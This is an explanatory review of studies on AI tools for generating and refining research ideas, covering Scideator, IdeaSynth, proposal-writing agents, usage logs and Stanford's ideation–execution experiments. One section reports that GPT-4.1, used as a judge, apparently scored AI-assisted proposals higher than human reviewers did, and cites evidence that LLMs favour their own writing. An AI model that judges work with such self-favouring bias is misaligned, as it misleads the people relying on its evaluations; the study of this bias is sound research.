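Students found the AI more helpful than they had expected, and its output needed less fixing, but it saved them less time than expected. They still thought it sped up their work, but their rating fell from about halfway between "moderately faster" (3) and "significantly faster" (4) to close to "moderately faster".

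The sample is too small to give much support to Chen and colleagues' suggestion that experience recalibrates people's expectations. Only 19 people in the questionnaire data belonged to AI teams, and not all of them answered both times. The published averages for single questions fit about 15 to 17 answers before the project and about 15 after it. The two averages for trust, for example, correspond to 41 points from 15 people and then 41 points from 14 people, so the average rose because one fewer person answered. One more student answering "not at all" the second time would have cut the rise from 0.20 to 0.07.

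The change in confidence is hard to interpret because the two questionnaires worded their answers differently. The first offered "neutral" as its middle answer and "confident" as the next one up, while the second offered "moderately" and "mostly". Someone who felt the same both times could easily have picked a lower number the second time. Students on the human teams also answered questionnaires, which might have shown how much attitudes to AI drifted over the same period without an AI partner, but the analysis covers only the AI teams.

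### The AI judge that preferred AI-assisted work

Chen and colleagues also had four LLMs score the same 70 proposals: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 72B. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human reviewers. Its scores were 0.48 points away from the human average, where a single human reviewer's scores were 0.57 points away. It did worse at saying which proposal was best, agreeing with the human panel on 55 per cent of the questions, against 70 per cent for a single reviewer. (That comparison flatters the humans a little, since each reviewer's own ranking is part of the panel's average.)

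A judge can score proposals accurately but rank them poorly, because most proposals get similar scores. A judge that gave every proposal about 3.5 would usually be close to the panel's score but wouldn't help anyone choose between two proposals. Similarly, Qwen's scores were about as close to the panel's as a single human's were, but its rankings had almost no relation to the panel's (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

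GPT-4.1 also scored the AI teams' proposals higher than the human teams', by 0.18 points for overall quality. It gave an overall score of at least 4 to 34 of the 36 AI-team proposals and 26 of the 34 human-team proposals. The human reviewers' average scores were that high for 10 AI-team proposals and 7 human-team proposals. GPT-4.1 and the human reviewers disagreed most on breadth of application, where GPT-4.1 scored the AI teams 0.35 points higher than the human teams and the reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower. If GPT-4.1 had been the only judge, the experiment would have shown a statistically significant benefit from working with AI (p = 0.036), which the human reviewers' scores did not show.

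The evidence that GPT-4.1 is biased is weaker than the evidence that the two sets of scores look different. That p-value counts each team's first and revised versions as independent proposals, though the same students wrote both and the idea usually changed little. A bias would be a gap between GPT-4.1 and the humans, and that gap has a p-value of 0.059 when averaged over all six ratings and 0.28 for overall quality alone. Pooling the six ratings without averaging them lowers the p-value to 0.011, but six scores for one page carry much less information than scores for six pages. The mismatch of questions is also a problem here, because GPT-4.1 may rate work on LLM hallucinations as more broadly applicable than human reviewers do. If AI teams got more such questions, its preference would have nothing to do with who wrote the proposals.

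*Ideation Arena* (2026), a larger study that draws on more than 6,000 comparisons by active researchers, also found that LLM judges persistently disagree with the researchers, especially about feasibility. All the ideas came from AI systems, however, so the study can't show whether LLM judges prefer AI-assisted work to work by people alone.

If GPT-4.1 does have such a preference, it may be responding to traces that AI leaves in a proposal. From the research question and the method, GPT-4.1 correctly identified which kind of team had written a proposal in 47 of the 70 cases, compared with about 35 expected from guessing. It got 42 right on a standardised version of the text, so it was probably relying partly on wording. Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that LLMs recognise and favour their own writing, but their experiment doesn't test whether this is what happened.

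### Scideator: recombining parts of papers

Some research groups have built software for developing research ideas and tested it on researchers. *Scideator* (Radensky, Shahid and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that divides a paper into three parts: a purpose (the problem), a mechanism (the proposed solution) and an evaluation (how its authors tested the solution). New ideas come from combining the purpose of one paper with the mechanism of another.

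The researcher enters a topic and a few papers. The software finds four very similar papers in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. GPT-4o then generates analogous problems and solutions and searches for papers about them, four from the same topic, four from the same subarea and four from a different part of computer science. It reduces every paper to short phrases for the three parts and shows the phrases as a menu.

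The researcher picks some of these phrases, or leaves the choice to the software, and GPT-4o writes four ideas at a time. For example, one participant combined "to personalize vocabulary learning" with "ai-generated virtual speakers". The result was an idea for a language-learning platform that would recognise the objects in a user's photographs and have virtual characters talk about them.

The software then checks whether the idea is novel. It gathers papers that might overlap with the idea, narrows them to the 100 most similar and then to ten, and passes their titles and abstracts to another model, o3-mini. The model labels the idea "novel" or "not novel" and gives a short reason. If the label is "not novel", the software suggests three variations, each with one part replaced.

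The novelty rule is lenient. An idea passes if it differs from all ten papers in at least one of its three parts, or combines the parts in a way that none of them does, so an old method applied to an old problem can count as new. The result also depends on finding the right ten papers. In a test on 58 ideas that were not new, the full system identified 90 per cent of them, but only 14 per cent when it ranked papers by general relevance instead of by their match with the idea's parts. A checker that rejected every idea would have scored 100 per cent on this test. Thirteen of the 58 came from a mixed set of 32 new and old ideas, on which the checker's labels agreed with those of two of the researchers about 80 per cent of the time.

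Radensky and colleagues tested Scideator with 22 computer-science researchers (16 PhD students, five master's students and one person working in industry). Each person spent 20 minutes generating ideas with Scideator and 20 minutes with a simpler tool, in random order and on different topics. The simpler tool also ran on GPT-4o. It let people choose among three given papers and type instructions, but had no menu of parts and no wider search.

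After each session, participants filled in the Creativity Support Index, a standard questionnaire that asks whether a tool helped them explore, express themselves, enjoy the work, become absorbed in it and get results worth the effort. The median score out of 100 was 70.5 for Scideator and 61.0 for the simpler tool (p < 0.01). The score for exploration improved most, and participants also said exploration mattered most when generating ideas.

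They rated the ideas from the two tools about the same. Each person picked two favourites from each session and rated them on seven-point scales. The median difference between the tools was zero for feasibility, specificity and imaginativeness, and a quarter of a point in favour of the simpler tool for impact. Participants rated their favourites from Scideator about half a point higher for novelty, which Radensky and colleagues don't consider a meaningful difference. Nobody outside the study rated the ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, therefore treats the result as a measure of people's experience with the tool, not of novelty as experts would judge it.

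It is hard to say what caused the better experience, because the tools differed in two other ways. Scideator drew on many more papers than the simpler tool, and nine of the 22 participants wanted more papers in the simpler tool or felt limited by the three they had. Scideator's instructions to GPT-4o also included detailed criteria for a good idea, which the simpler tool's instructions left out. The advantage may come from splitting papers into parts, or from having more papers and a better prompt. Parts from distant papers should have produced the most surprising ideas, but participants mostly chose parts from the papers they had been given or from closely related ones, and many avoided the distant ones because they seemed off-topic.

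Participants could use the novelty checker only after they had finished generating ideas, and a change in the setup left 17 usable participants. The checker didn't make them significantly more confident in their own judgement of novelty. But they changed their own ratings more when it labelled an idea "not novel" than when it labelled one "novel" or when they had no checker. This makes sense, because a list of ten papers can show that an idea is old if one of them overlaps with it, but can't show that the idea is new. Three participants found the list of papers more useful than the verdict. One of them ignored the model's reasons because they could be "kind of made up".

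### IdeaSynth: building up a single idea

For *IdeaSynth*, Pu, Feng and colleagues (2024) first interviewed eight researchers. Many said they had plenty of broad ideas but struggled to turn them into projects, so their tool starts from an idea the researcher already has.

The researcher works on a canvas of linked boxes, each holding a research question, a proposed solution, a way to evaluate it or the contribution it would make. The researcher also collects relevant papers, which GPT-3.5-turbo summarises. For any box, GPT-4-turbo can then use those papers to generate a clarifying question, alternatives or a draft of the next part. It also rates how well two linked boxes fit together, on a scale from red to green, and suggests how to strengthen the link. Finally, the researcher selects a path through the boxes and the model turns it into a research brief of about 12 sentences.

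One participant working on cultural bias in LLMs had separate solution boxes for adding more varied training data and collecting feedback on bias. The link between them suggested a way to measure whether the extra data was working, which became the centre of the plan.

In the main study, 20 researchers in NLP or human-computer interaction, who all had or were pursuing a PhD, each spent 30 minutes with IdeaSynth and 30 minutes with a comparison tool. The comparison tool was a text editor with the same four headings, the same paper search, a chat window running on the same model and a button that rewrote the draft as a research brief. This was a demanding test because the comparison tool offered most of what people would get from a good chatbot and a search engine.

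On a seven-point scale, participants agreed more strongly with IdeaSynth than with the other tool that they had explored alternative versions of their idea (5.40 vs. 3.65) and expanded their first idea with more detail (6.05 vs. 4.45). They also felt more successful (5.15 vs. 4.55). But their ratings of their finished briefs for novelty, impact, specificity, feasibility and relevance did not differ significantly between the tools. With only 20 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

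Pu and colleagues report one significant result that involves quality. When they tested the ratings for impact, feasibility, confidence about the literature and exploration of alternatives together, IdeaSynth did better (p < 0.05). But only exploration differed clearly when they tested each rating separately, so the combined result is mostly evidence about exploration.

According to activity logs, participants using IdeaSynth spent 37 per cent of their time on actions that called on the AI and 19 per cent writing. With the text editor, they spent 13 per cent on AI actions and 65 per cent writing. One participant said they had mostly used the editor "to basically prosify the idea" they already had. Participants collected about the same number of papers with each tool and were about equally confident in their grasp of the literature.

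Seven of the 20 then used IdeaSynth on their own projects for at least three days and at least an hour in total. Five said they would like to keep using it. Four had doubts about trusting its summaries and suggestions, and one of those four didn't trust it to judge novelty. This part of the study had no comparison tool and relied only on interviews.

### Better sessions, similar ideas

The three studies fit together better than their headlines suggest.

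| Study | How people felt about working with the tool | How they rated their own ideas | How outsiders rated the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | More helpful than expected, but less of a time-saver | Not measured | No reliable difference |
| Radensky and colleagues | More creativity support | About the same, slightly lower on impact | Not measured |
| Pu and colleagues | More exploration, more success | No reliable difference | Not measured |

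None of these studies can directly test whether people overrate their ideas after using an AI tool, because none collected both users' and outside experts' ratings of the same ideas. The studies do show a gap between how the session felt and how the ideas turned out. Where users rated their own ideas, they enjoyed exploring but rated the results about the same as before.

Part of this may come from the choice of questions in the questionnaires. IdeaSynth is designed to generate alternatives, so users' reports of exploring more of them mainly confirm that the feature works. Participants can also tell which tool is the new one, and some will rate it generously out of politeness.

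Half an hour may also be too short for exploring more versions of an idea to improve a proposal. Looking at ten versions instead of four helps only if one of the extra versions is better and the researcher can recognise it. Judging early ideas is hard, and one IdeaSynth participant said their ratings reflected the particular idea they had come up with and had little to do with the tool. The benefits might appear later, when a first plan fails and the researcher remembers the alternatives, but neither study followed the ideas for long enough to find out.

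*LitPivot* (2026) relies on researchers' own ratings of novelty, feasibility and usefulness, arguing that judging an untried idea is noisy anyway and that a researcher's own view of an early idea is a useful signal. This argument has some merit, because someone about to work on a project for two years needs to believe in it. But they may not know of an earlier paper with the same idea that an outside specialist might recognise. A few specialists could score the ideas from these studies blind in several afternoons, since Scideator's 22 participants chose 88 favourites between them and IdeaSynth's 20 wrote 40 briefs. Pu and colleagues suggest asking senior professors to assess early ideas.

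### Newer and larger studies

Several tool studies from 2026 are smaller still. *ResearchCube* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers drag ideas around a three-dimensional space whose axes are trade-offs, such as theory-driven versus data-driven. Ding, Wang and colleagues tested it with 11 researchers and mainly report what the participants said. In *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (2026), six PhD researchers rated a tool's ideas for their own research problems an average of 3.22 out of 5 for novelty and 3.00 for usefulness.

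Two much larger studies from 2026 tested something else. Wang and colleagues sent feedback on papers that authors had already drafted and posted online. The comparisons in *Ideation Arena* are useful for measuring what AI can do alone, but they don't show what a researcher does with its help. They are also much quicker to collect, since rating an idea probably takes a few minutes, while developing one with two different tools takes an expert an hour or two.

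The tool studies also used models that are now several generations old. Scideator ran on GPT-4o, and IdeaSynth ran on GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo. A stronger model would presumably write better suggestions, but it would also improve the comparison tools, which ran on the same models. A plain chatbot that can search the literature now does much of what Scideator and IdeaSynth added in 2024, so their advantage over a chatbot may have shrunk even if researchers get more out of AI than they did then. Both comparisons gave people an LLM in every session, so neither shows how much better or worse a proposal would have been without one.

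## What work is left to the researcher when AI drafts the idea?

IdeaSynth's users wrote much less than people using a text editor and spent more of their time on the AI features. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, tested software that goes further and can write a whole research proposal from a few keywords. They asked how much control researchers need over such software, and what researchers spend their effort on once it does the drafting.

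The system has three agents, which are LLM-based programs that carry out several steps without a new prompt for each. The Ideator turns keywords into short "seed" ideas. The Writer searches for papers and expands one seed into a proposal with a literature review, research goals and a study plan. The Evaluator criticises the proposal and suggests improvements. GPT-4.1 ran the first two agents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the Evaluator because a model may favour its own text.

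### Three levels of control

Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 54 researchers to one of three versions, 18 to each. All three let people enter keywords, choose a seed idea and edit it, but they differed in what people could do next.

| Stage | Low control | Medium control | Intensive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | The software picks the papers | Search for papers and select them | Same as medium |
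| Text | Ask for a new full proposal | Also prompt for changes to one section | Also edit the text directly, or highlight a passage for the AI to rewrite |
| Evaluation | Accept the suggested revision or keep the old version | Set the criteria and choose among suggested improvements | Also respond to criticisms, ask for more and reword the improvements |

The participants were working researchers, unlike the students in Chen and colleagues' study. Forty were PhD students, seven were postdocs and seven were professors or research scientists, in fields from chemistry to sociology. Liu and colleagues checked that they had published recently and already used LLMs in their research, so the study provides little evidence about sceptics. Each person spent 35 to 40 minutes developing a new idea in their own field, then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

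In a pilot, each person tried all three versions. That took more than two hours, which tired people, and they preferred their later ideas because by then they had learned the system. Giving each person only one version solved both problems but left few people per version. Liu and colleagues calculated that they needed 160 participants to detect a medium-sized difference. They settled on 54, or 18 per version, because recruiting 160 for long interviews wasn't practical and 18 is a typical sample in their field.

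### Did more control help?

Participants rated creativity support on the questionnaire that Radensky and colleagues used for Scideator, and effort on the NASA Task Load Index, which measures how demanding a task felt. The weighted creativity score gives more weight to the aspects each person said mattered most to them.

| Average score | Low | Medium | Intensive | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity support, weighted | 59.7 | 53.1 | 63.2 | 0.35 |
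| Creativity support, unweighted | 66.8 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 0.16 |
| Effort | 50.4 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 0.88 |

The first of the study's three main findings is that support doesn't rise steadily with control, since the medium group scored lowest, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, suggesting that medium control gave people enough options to be a burden but too few to make them feel in charge. However, if control had no effect, the medium group would still score either highest or lowest two times in three by chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the intensive group's score anywhere from 4 points below the medium group's to 24 points above it. The data are compatible with a dip in the middle, a steady rise or no effect.

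The scores also exclude three people, one from each group, because an outlier-detection program flagged their answers as extreme. This is risky because those answers are the outcome being measured. In a group of 17 or 18, one person who scores 50 points away from the rest moves the average by about three points.

Within each group, people who found the task more demanding tended to find the software less supportive. The correlation was −0.56 for low control (p = 0.03), −0.57 for medium (p = 0.02) and −0.21 for intensive (p = 0.43). Liu and colleagues conclude that intensive control gave a better balance between effort and support. But in groups this small, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between −0.57 and −0.21 about a quarter of the time. With the unweighted scores, none of the three correlations is significant.

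The groups' logged activity did differ significantly. People with low control asked for a full proposal about 12 times an hour, against about six for the other groups (p = 0.004). That was their only way to change the draft, so the difference mostly reflects the design. People with medium control accepted about twice as many suggested improvements as those with low control (p = 0.016). People with intensive control could edit the text themselves but saved an average of only 2.5 edits an hour, or one or two in a session. They more often highlighted a passage and told the AI what to change.

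Nobody outside the study rated the proposals, so it can't show whether more control leads to better ones.

### From having ideas to checking them

The second finding, which rests entirely on the interviews, is that researchers' effort moved from producing ideas to verifying them. Participants said the software made it easy to get a draft, but they then had to check its citations, judge its methods and work out whether the study was possible. This meant checking reasoning they had taken no part in, which is harder than checking your own. One PhD student described adopting "a reviewer mindset", because the researcher is responsible for whatever goes to a journal.

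Some researchers couldn't check the software's suggestions. It proposed social network analysis to one PhD student, who didn't know the method well enough to judge whether it suited the question. Tools that draw on other fields will often cause this problem, since the suggestions a researcher finds most novel may be the ones they are least able to judge. Others knew their subject but had trouble controlling the output. One got the length of a biological material added to the plan by asking for it, and the figures fell in the range their supervisor had suggested. But when another highlighted a sentence and asked for more detail, the software replaced the whole paragraph and lost important information. Such editing problems may have eased since the study took place in 2025.

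Several participants liked a draft at first and doubted it later. One said the ideas looked "very fancy" but the team couldn't carry them out. Others found their drafts feasible but too similar to existing research. Participants also spent effort on using the software, for example comparing versions to see what a request had changed.

The flat effort scores are consistent with effort shifting from thinking to checking, but they don't show that it did, because the questionnaire doesn't separate the two. The study also had no group that wrote a proposal without AI, so participants were comparing the session with their memories of writing past proposals. A better test would time both activities, with and without the software.

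Researchers also may not do the checking that AI leaves to them. One participant with intensive control, the version that allowed the closest supervision, said it was easy to accept the output as true because it cited papers and sounded reasonable. The same person said that writing things out by hand helped them think more deeply. A postdoc similarly said that writing literature reviews is tedious but often leads to discoveries. If some researchers notice the flaws in an idea while drafting it, software that drafts for them removes one of the ways they check it.

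### Whose idea is it?

After the task, each participant divided the credit for the proposal between themselves and the AI by percentage, then labelled the proposal as human work, AI work or co-created work. Of the 51 people in the analysis, eight (16 per cent) chose human work, 16 (31 per cent) chose AI work and 27 (53 per cent) chose co-created work.

After about 40 minutes, nearly a third of these researchers felt that a proposal in their own field was the AI's work. Liu and colleagues ran no significance tests on these answers because the groups were too small. They report that people who called the proposal human work gave themselves most of the credit at every level of control, and people who called it AI work gave most of the credit to the AI. This is nearly true by definition, since few people would take 90 per cent of the credit and then call the proposal the AI's. The answers from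 the co-created group are more informative.

| Who got more credit for co-created proposals | Low | Medium | Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The AI | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Equal | 2 | 3 | 1 |

These add up to 25, although Liu and colleagues count 27 co-created proposals. The medium group leaned towards the AI and the other two groups towards the researcher, but moving two or three people would erase the pattern.

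Liu and colleagues' third finding, that ownership is "negotiated" between human and AI, comes mainly from the interviews. These suggest that control mattered so little because people used different rules for assigning credit. Two participants with intensive control both said the main idea was theirs. One took 70 per cent of the credit, reasoning that the idea is what counts in a proposal, while the other gave the AI 80 per cent because it had supplied the technical details. Several people with low control felt they owned the result because they had arrived with a well-developed idea and put the details in their prompts. One had already narrowed down the proteins and molecules to study. Others had typed only a few keywords and gave the AI more credit.

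Feeling ownership of an idea has no legal force, and researchers have to defend their work however much of it they attribute to the AI. But someone who sees a proposal as the AI's may be less willing to spend three years on it, and a forty-minute study is too short to test this.

### An AI that asks questions

Liu and colleagues varied how closely people could supervise an AI that did the writing, while Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, varied whether the AI did the writing at all. The second study randomly assigned 486 people to five conditions, and each person came up with an idea and then refined it. In the question mode, the LLM asked questions meant to make people think further; in the suggestion mode, it gave tips for improving the idea; and in the model-led mode, it rewrote the idea itself. A fourth group used an ordinary chatbot and a fifth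 had no AI.

Participants took a version of a standard creativity test that asks for new uses for a familiar object, in this case car sensors. They weren't developing their own research. Car industry experts rated the quality of the ideas, and participants rated how much the ideas felt like their own. To measure diversity, Maier and colleagues used software that converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The closer these numbers are within a group of ideas, the less diverse the group is.

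The model-led mode improved quality substantially, but the ideas became more alike and people felt less ownership of them. The two human-led modes also improved quality, without reducing diversity or ownership. Maier and colleagues report that the question mode even increased diversity. A second experiment, in which 640 people worked on product ideas, supported the findings.

This is better evidence than the comparison of control levels because each group had nearly 100 people instead of 17, outside experts judged the ideas, and one group had no AI. But the diversity measure is based on the text of the descriptions, so if an LLM rewrites a hundred ideas in the same style, the ideas may look more alike than they are. This can't explain the drop in ownership, and it matters less for the question mode, where people did their own writing.

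The result also suggests another reason why control made little difference to ownership in Liu and colleagues' study. The AI wrote the first full draft at all three levels, so even people with intensive control worked in something like Maier and colleagues' model-led mode with extra editing tools. An AI that asks questions might leave researchers more of the thinking, but nobody has shown that this works for research proposals. A scientist who has spent years on a problem may already have asked themselves most of the questions.

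For an individual applicant, the model-led mode may be best because it gives a better idea for less work. But the ideas are less varied as a group, which is a problem for anyone who needs a range of them, such as a funder reading 500 proposals.

### Who supplies the question in everyday use

Everyone in Liu and colleagues' experiment began with seed ideas from the software, but scientists mostly use ChatGPT differently. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 智东西 on Liao and colleagues' study, breaks down the messages about research ideas.

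| What the scientist did | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had | 36% |
| Supplied a specific question and asked for help with it | 35% |
| Asked ChatGPT to propose research questions | 23% |
| Unclear | 6% |

The scientist brought the question or the idea in about seven messages out of ten. That figure counts messages, so it doesn't show what share of the ideas came from scientists. A scientist might set a project's direction with a single request for ten research questions, then send 30 messages refining the one they picked. According to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), Chris Liao told reporters that an important open question is how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers.

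Liao and colleagues also found that, after about a third of requests on average, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its response. 智东西 reports that the rate was highest for writing and communication, at 38 per cent, and was 34 per cent for both research software and analysing evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

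Follow-up messages are a poor measure of whether people checked an answer. They include requests for a shorter paragraph but not citation checks in the library, which the chat doesn't record. The two-thirds of requests without a follow-up include answers that were fine and answers that people checked elsewhere, gave up on or never checked. To protect privacy, the researchers saw only the categories that software assigned to the messages, so nobody could read a sample to check the sorting.

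### Time saved and time spent checking

Liao and colleagues also surveyed 251 of the scientists, who thought developing ideas would take about twice as long without AI, and coding nearly three times as long. The most common difficulty, named by 45 per cent, was the time it takes to check and correct the output. This fits what Liu and colleagues heard in their interviews, and it comes from a larger group using the tool for their real work.

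The speed-up figures are less convincing. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told reporters that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. The students in Chen and colleagues' study found that AI sped up their ideation less than they had expected.

Google's *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern. It surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Gemini. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output. The gain would be smaller than seven hours if they counted only the time saved on drafting and didn't subtract the time spent checking.

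If ideas became easier to produce but experiments didn't become easier to run, one would expect a backlog. If a laboratory can test five ideas a year, going from ten candidates to 30 means rejecting 25 instead of five, so more of the researcher's job becomes choosing what to drop. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, an article about Google's study, Hall notes that AI is helping less in the lab. After a single session, one of Liu and colleagues' participants worried that the tool made it "too easy" to come up with ideas and that they could never carry out that much research.

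OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell the tools they studied, which is a reason for caution, although the OpenAI and Google studies both report unflattering results, such as the time people lose to checking. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. Logs and surveys also can't show cause. For example, scientists with long lists of untested hypotheses may have had them before AI.

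OpenAI could have learned more from its programme by comparing applicants who got free access with those who didn't. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 places, and allocated the first 10,000 places by lottery. Liao and colleagues studied only people who had got in. Following both winners and losers for two years would come close to a randomized trial of access to a better AI. Even if some losers used another model, the comparison would be far better evidence than the winners' own estimates.

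### What scientists want to keep for themselves

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* is based on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2 is a non-profit research institute that builds AI tools for science, and it found the interviewees through an earlier survey. Their views are therefore a useful list of concerns but don't show how common those concerns are.

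The interviewees were happy to let AI handle large datasets, code, records of procedures and administrative work, partly to free time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas. But they wanted to verify more than the final answer. Several checked summaries against the original papers. They worried about small errors in confident prose and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 argues that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and which files it opened. A proposal can be correct in every sentence and still mislead because the agent never found a paper that contradicts it, and rereading the proposal won't reveal the omission.

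Some interviewees also wanted to keep doing work that an AI could do. An early-career biologist deliberately limits their use of AI while learning skills they hope to teach to future students. A research scientist in Liu and colleagues' study compared this to flying, where pilots use autopilot but train repeatedly so they can take over. The scientist thought junior researchers should be the most careful, because without enough preparation they may let the AI's output set the limits of their research.

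## Are AI-generated ideas as good as they first look to experts?

In two linked experiments at Stanford University, experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones on paper, but the AI ideas lost that lead once researchers had carried them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked NLP researchers to rate written proposals for AI and human ideas without telling them which were which. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid other researchers to carry out 43 of those ideas and had experts rate the finished projects. Several people who tried Liu, Choi and colleagues' proposal-writing software also liked a draft at first and doubted it later.

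### Making AI and human ideas comparable

Si and colleagues limited the ideas to prompting research, which looks for better ways to word and sequence instructions to an LLM. A doctoral student can usually finish such a project in a month or two. Forty-nine researchers, most of them PhD students, each chose one of seven topics, including coding, mathematics and social bias, and had ten days to write an idea. They earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas, and spent 5.5 hours on average. The LLM system supplied one idea on the same topic for each human idea, so neither side could gain by picking more fashionable topics.

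The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worked in five steps:

1. It searched Semantic Scholar for up to 120 papers on the topic and scored them for relevance and interest.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. About half the time, the prompt included ten of the best papers. The prompt also listed earlier titles, to discourage repeats.
3. It discarded near-duplicates, using software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas survived.
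4. It expanded each survivor into a full proposal, then dropped any that seemed infeasible or that the model judged equivalent to one of the ten most similar papers. This removed only about 1 per cent.
5. It ranked the rest in a five-round tournament, in which the model repeatedly picked the better of two proposals.

The top-ranked proposals became the AI group. Si also picked 49 of the system's proposals by hand to form a third group, 17 of which were in the AI group too. Si had expected the AI to beat the humans, while the two co-authors had expected no difference.

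Every proposal followed one template, from a title and problem statement to a fallback plan. An LLM reworded them all into the same style, and Si checked that each human idea had kept its content. In a small test, experts were no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones. The AI ideas probably stayed longer, though, because they averaged about 1,190 words and the human ones about 900, and the rewording instructions forbade adding or cutting content. Reviewers may have taken the extra detail as a sign of care.

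### The first verdict

Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each. Some had also written ideas, but nobody reviewed their own. The table shows the average scores out of ten.

| Rating | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
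| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas still scored higher on novelty when Si and colleagues averaged each idea's reviews and counted the idea once (p = 0.03), and when they compared each reviewer's scores for the two kinds of idea. On the review form, a 5 meant an idea differed from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant it probably differed enough. The typical AI idea was therefore near the line between the two, and the typical human idea was just below a 5. Chance could easily explain the differences in feasibility. The AI ideas were no better overall unless Si had picked them, and even then the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06 when each idea counted once).

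An idea's overall score correlated strongly with its novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with its feasibility (0.10), so reviewers gave almost no weight to whether anyone could do the project. They did notice practical problems in some AI proposals, such as vagueness about how a step would work or datasets that didn't fit the question. One proposal called for further training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Reviewers tended to find the human ideas more closely tied to existing research and therefore less exciting.

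### After a hundred hours of work

For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each person named their preferred topics and got a random idea from those topics, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones. One dropped out because the idea was too vague, and the rest left for personal reasons. Those who finished spent an average of 103 hours, and each submitted code and a four-page paper. A new panel of 58 experts reviewed the projects blind, with four or five reviewers for each.

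| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas fell further on all four scores. The p-values for excitement, effectiveness and overall quality were below the strict 0.005 standard for new claims, but the p-value for novelty was 0.025.

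Once the ideas were carried out, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but the evidence for this reversal is weak. Si and colleagues found significant differences (p = 0.01) in excitement, effectiveness and overall quality when they counted all 181 reviews separately. But the reviews cover only 43 projects, so they aren't independent. The tests were also one-sided, counting a difference in only one direction, which makes a small p-value easier to get. With one average score per project and a two-sided test, the p-values ran from 0.18 to 0.59. Si and colleagues had registered a prediction that the final scores would differ, and they acknowledge that they can't confirm it.

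For novelty, the AI ideas' scores fell 1.04 points further than the human ideas' scores. The AI ideas started 0.87 points ahead and finished 0.17 behind, so about five-sixths of that difference comes from the loss of their early lead. For the overall score, the lost lead accounts for 0.79 of the 1.35-point difference. The study gives good evidence that the lead vanished, but much less evidence that the human ideas were better in the end.

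Some of the fall may be due to chance, because ideas with unusually generous first ratings tend to get lower ones from a second panel, whatever happens in between. The 24 AI ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness before anyone carried them out, while both groups of AI ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5. Chance could therefore explain perhaps half a point of the 1.88-point fall in effectiveness. It explains little or none of the fall in novelty, because the 24 ideas' first novelty ratings were about as high as those of AI ideas generally.

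### Why did the AI ideas fall further?

Si and colleagues checked several other explanations. One was that the people carrying out AI ideas might have altered them more. Participants had to list every change they made, and they reported an average of 3.1 changes per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea, all to details such as datasets, metrics and prompt wording.

Six AI ideas did lose something valuable, because they called for people to judge the results and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One of the six was about adapting an LLM's answers to different cultures. An early reviewer had praised its planned analysis with native speakers, but a reviewer of the finished project complained that nobody had checked the output by hand. Leaving out all six ideas barely changed the average overall fall, from 1.98 points to 2.01.

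Poor work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain the fall either. Reviewers gave the AI and human projects almost the same scores for following the original plan (6.42 and 6.48 out of ten) and identical scores for code quality. People with AI ideas spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours against 113 for human ideas. Si and colleagues attribute this difference to the small sample. The AI projects may have been less polished because people spent less time on them, or some of the AI ideas may have reached a dead end sooner.

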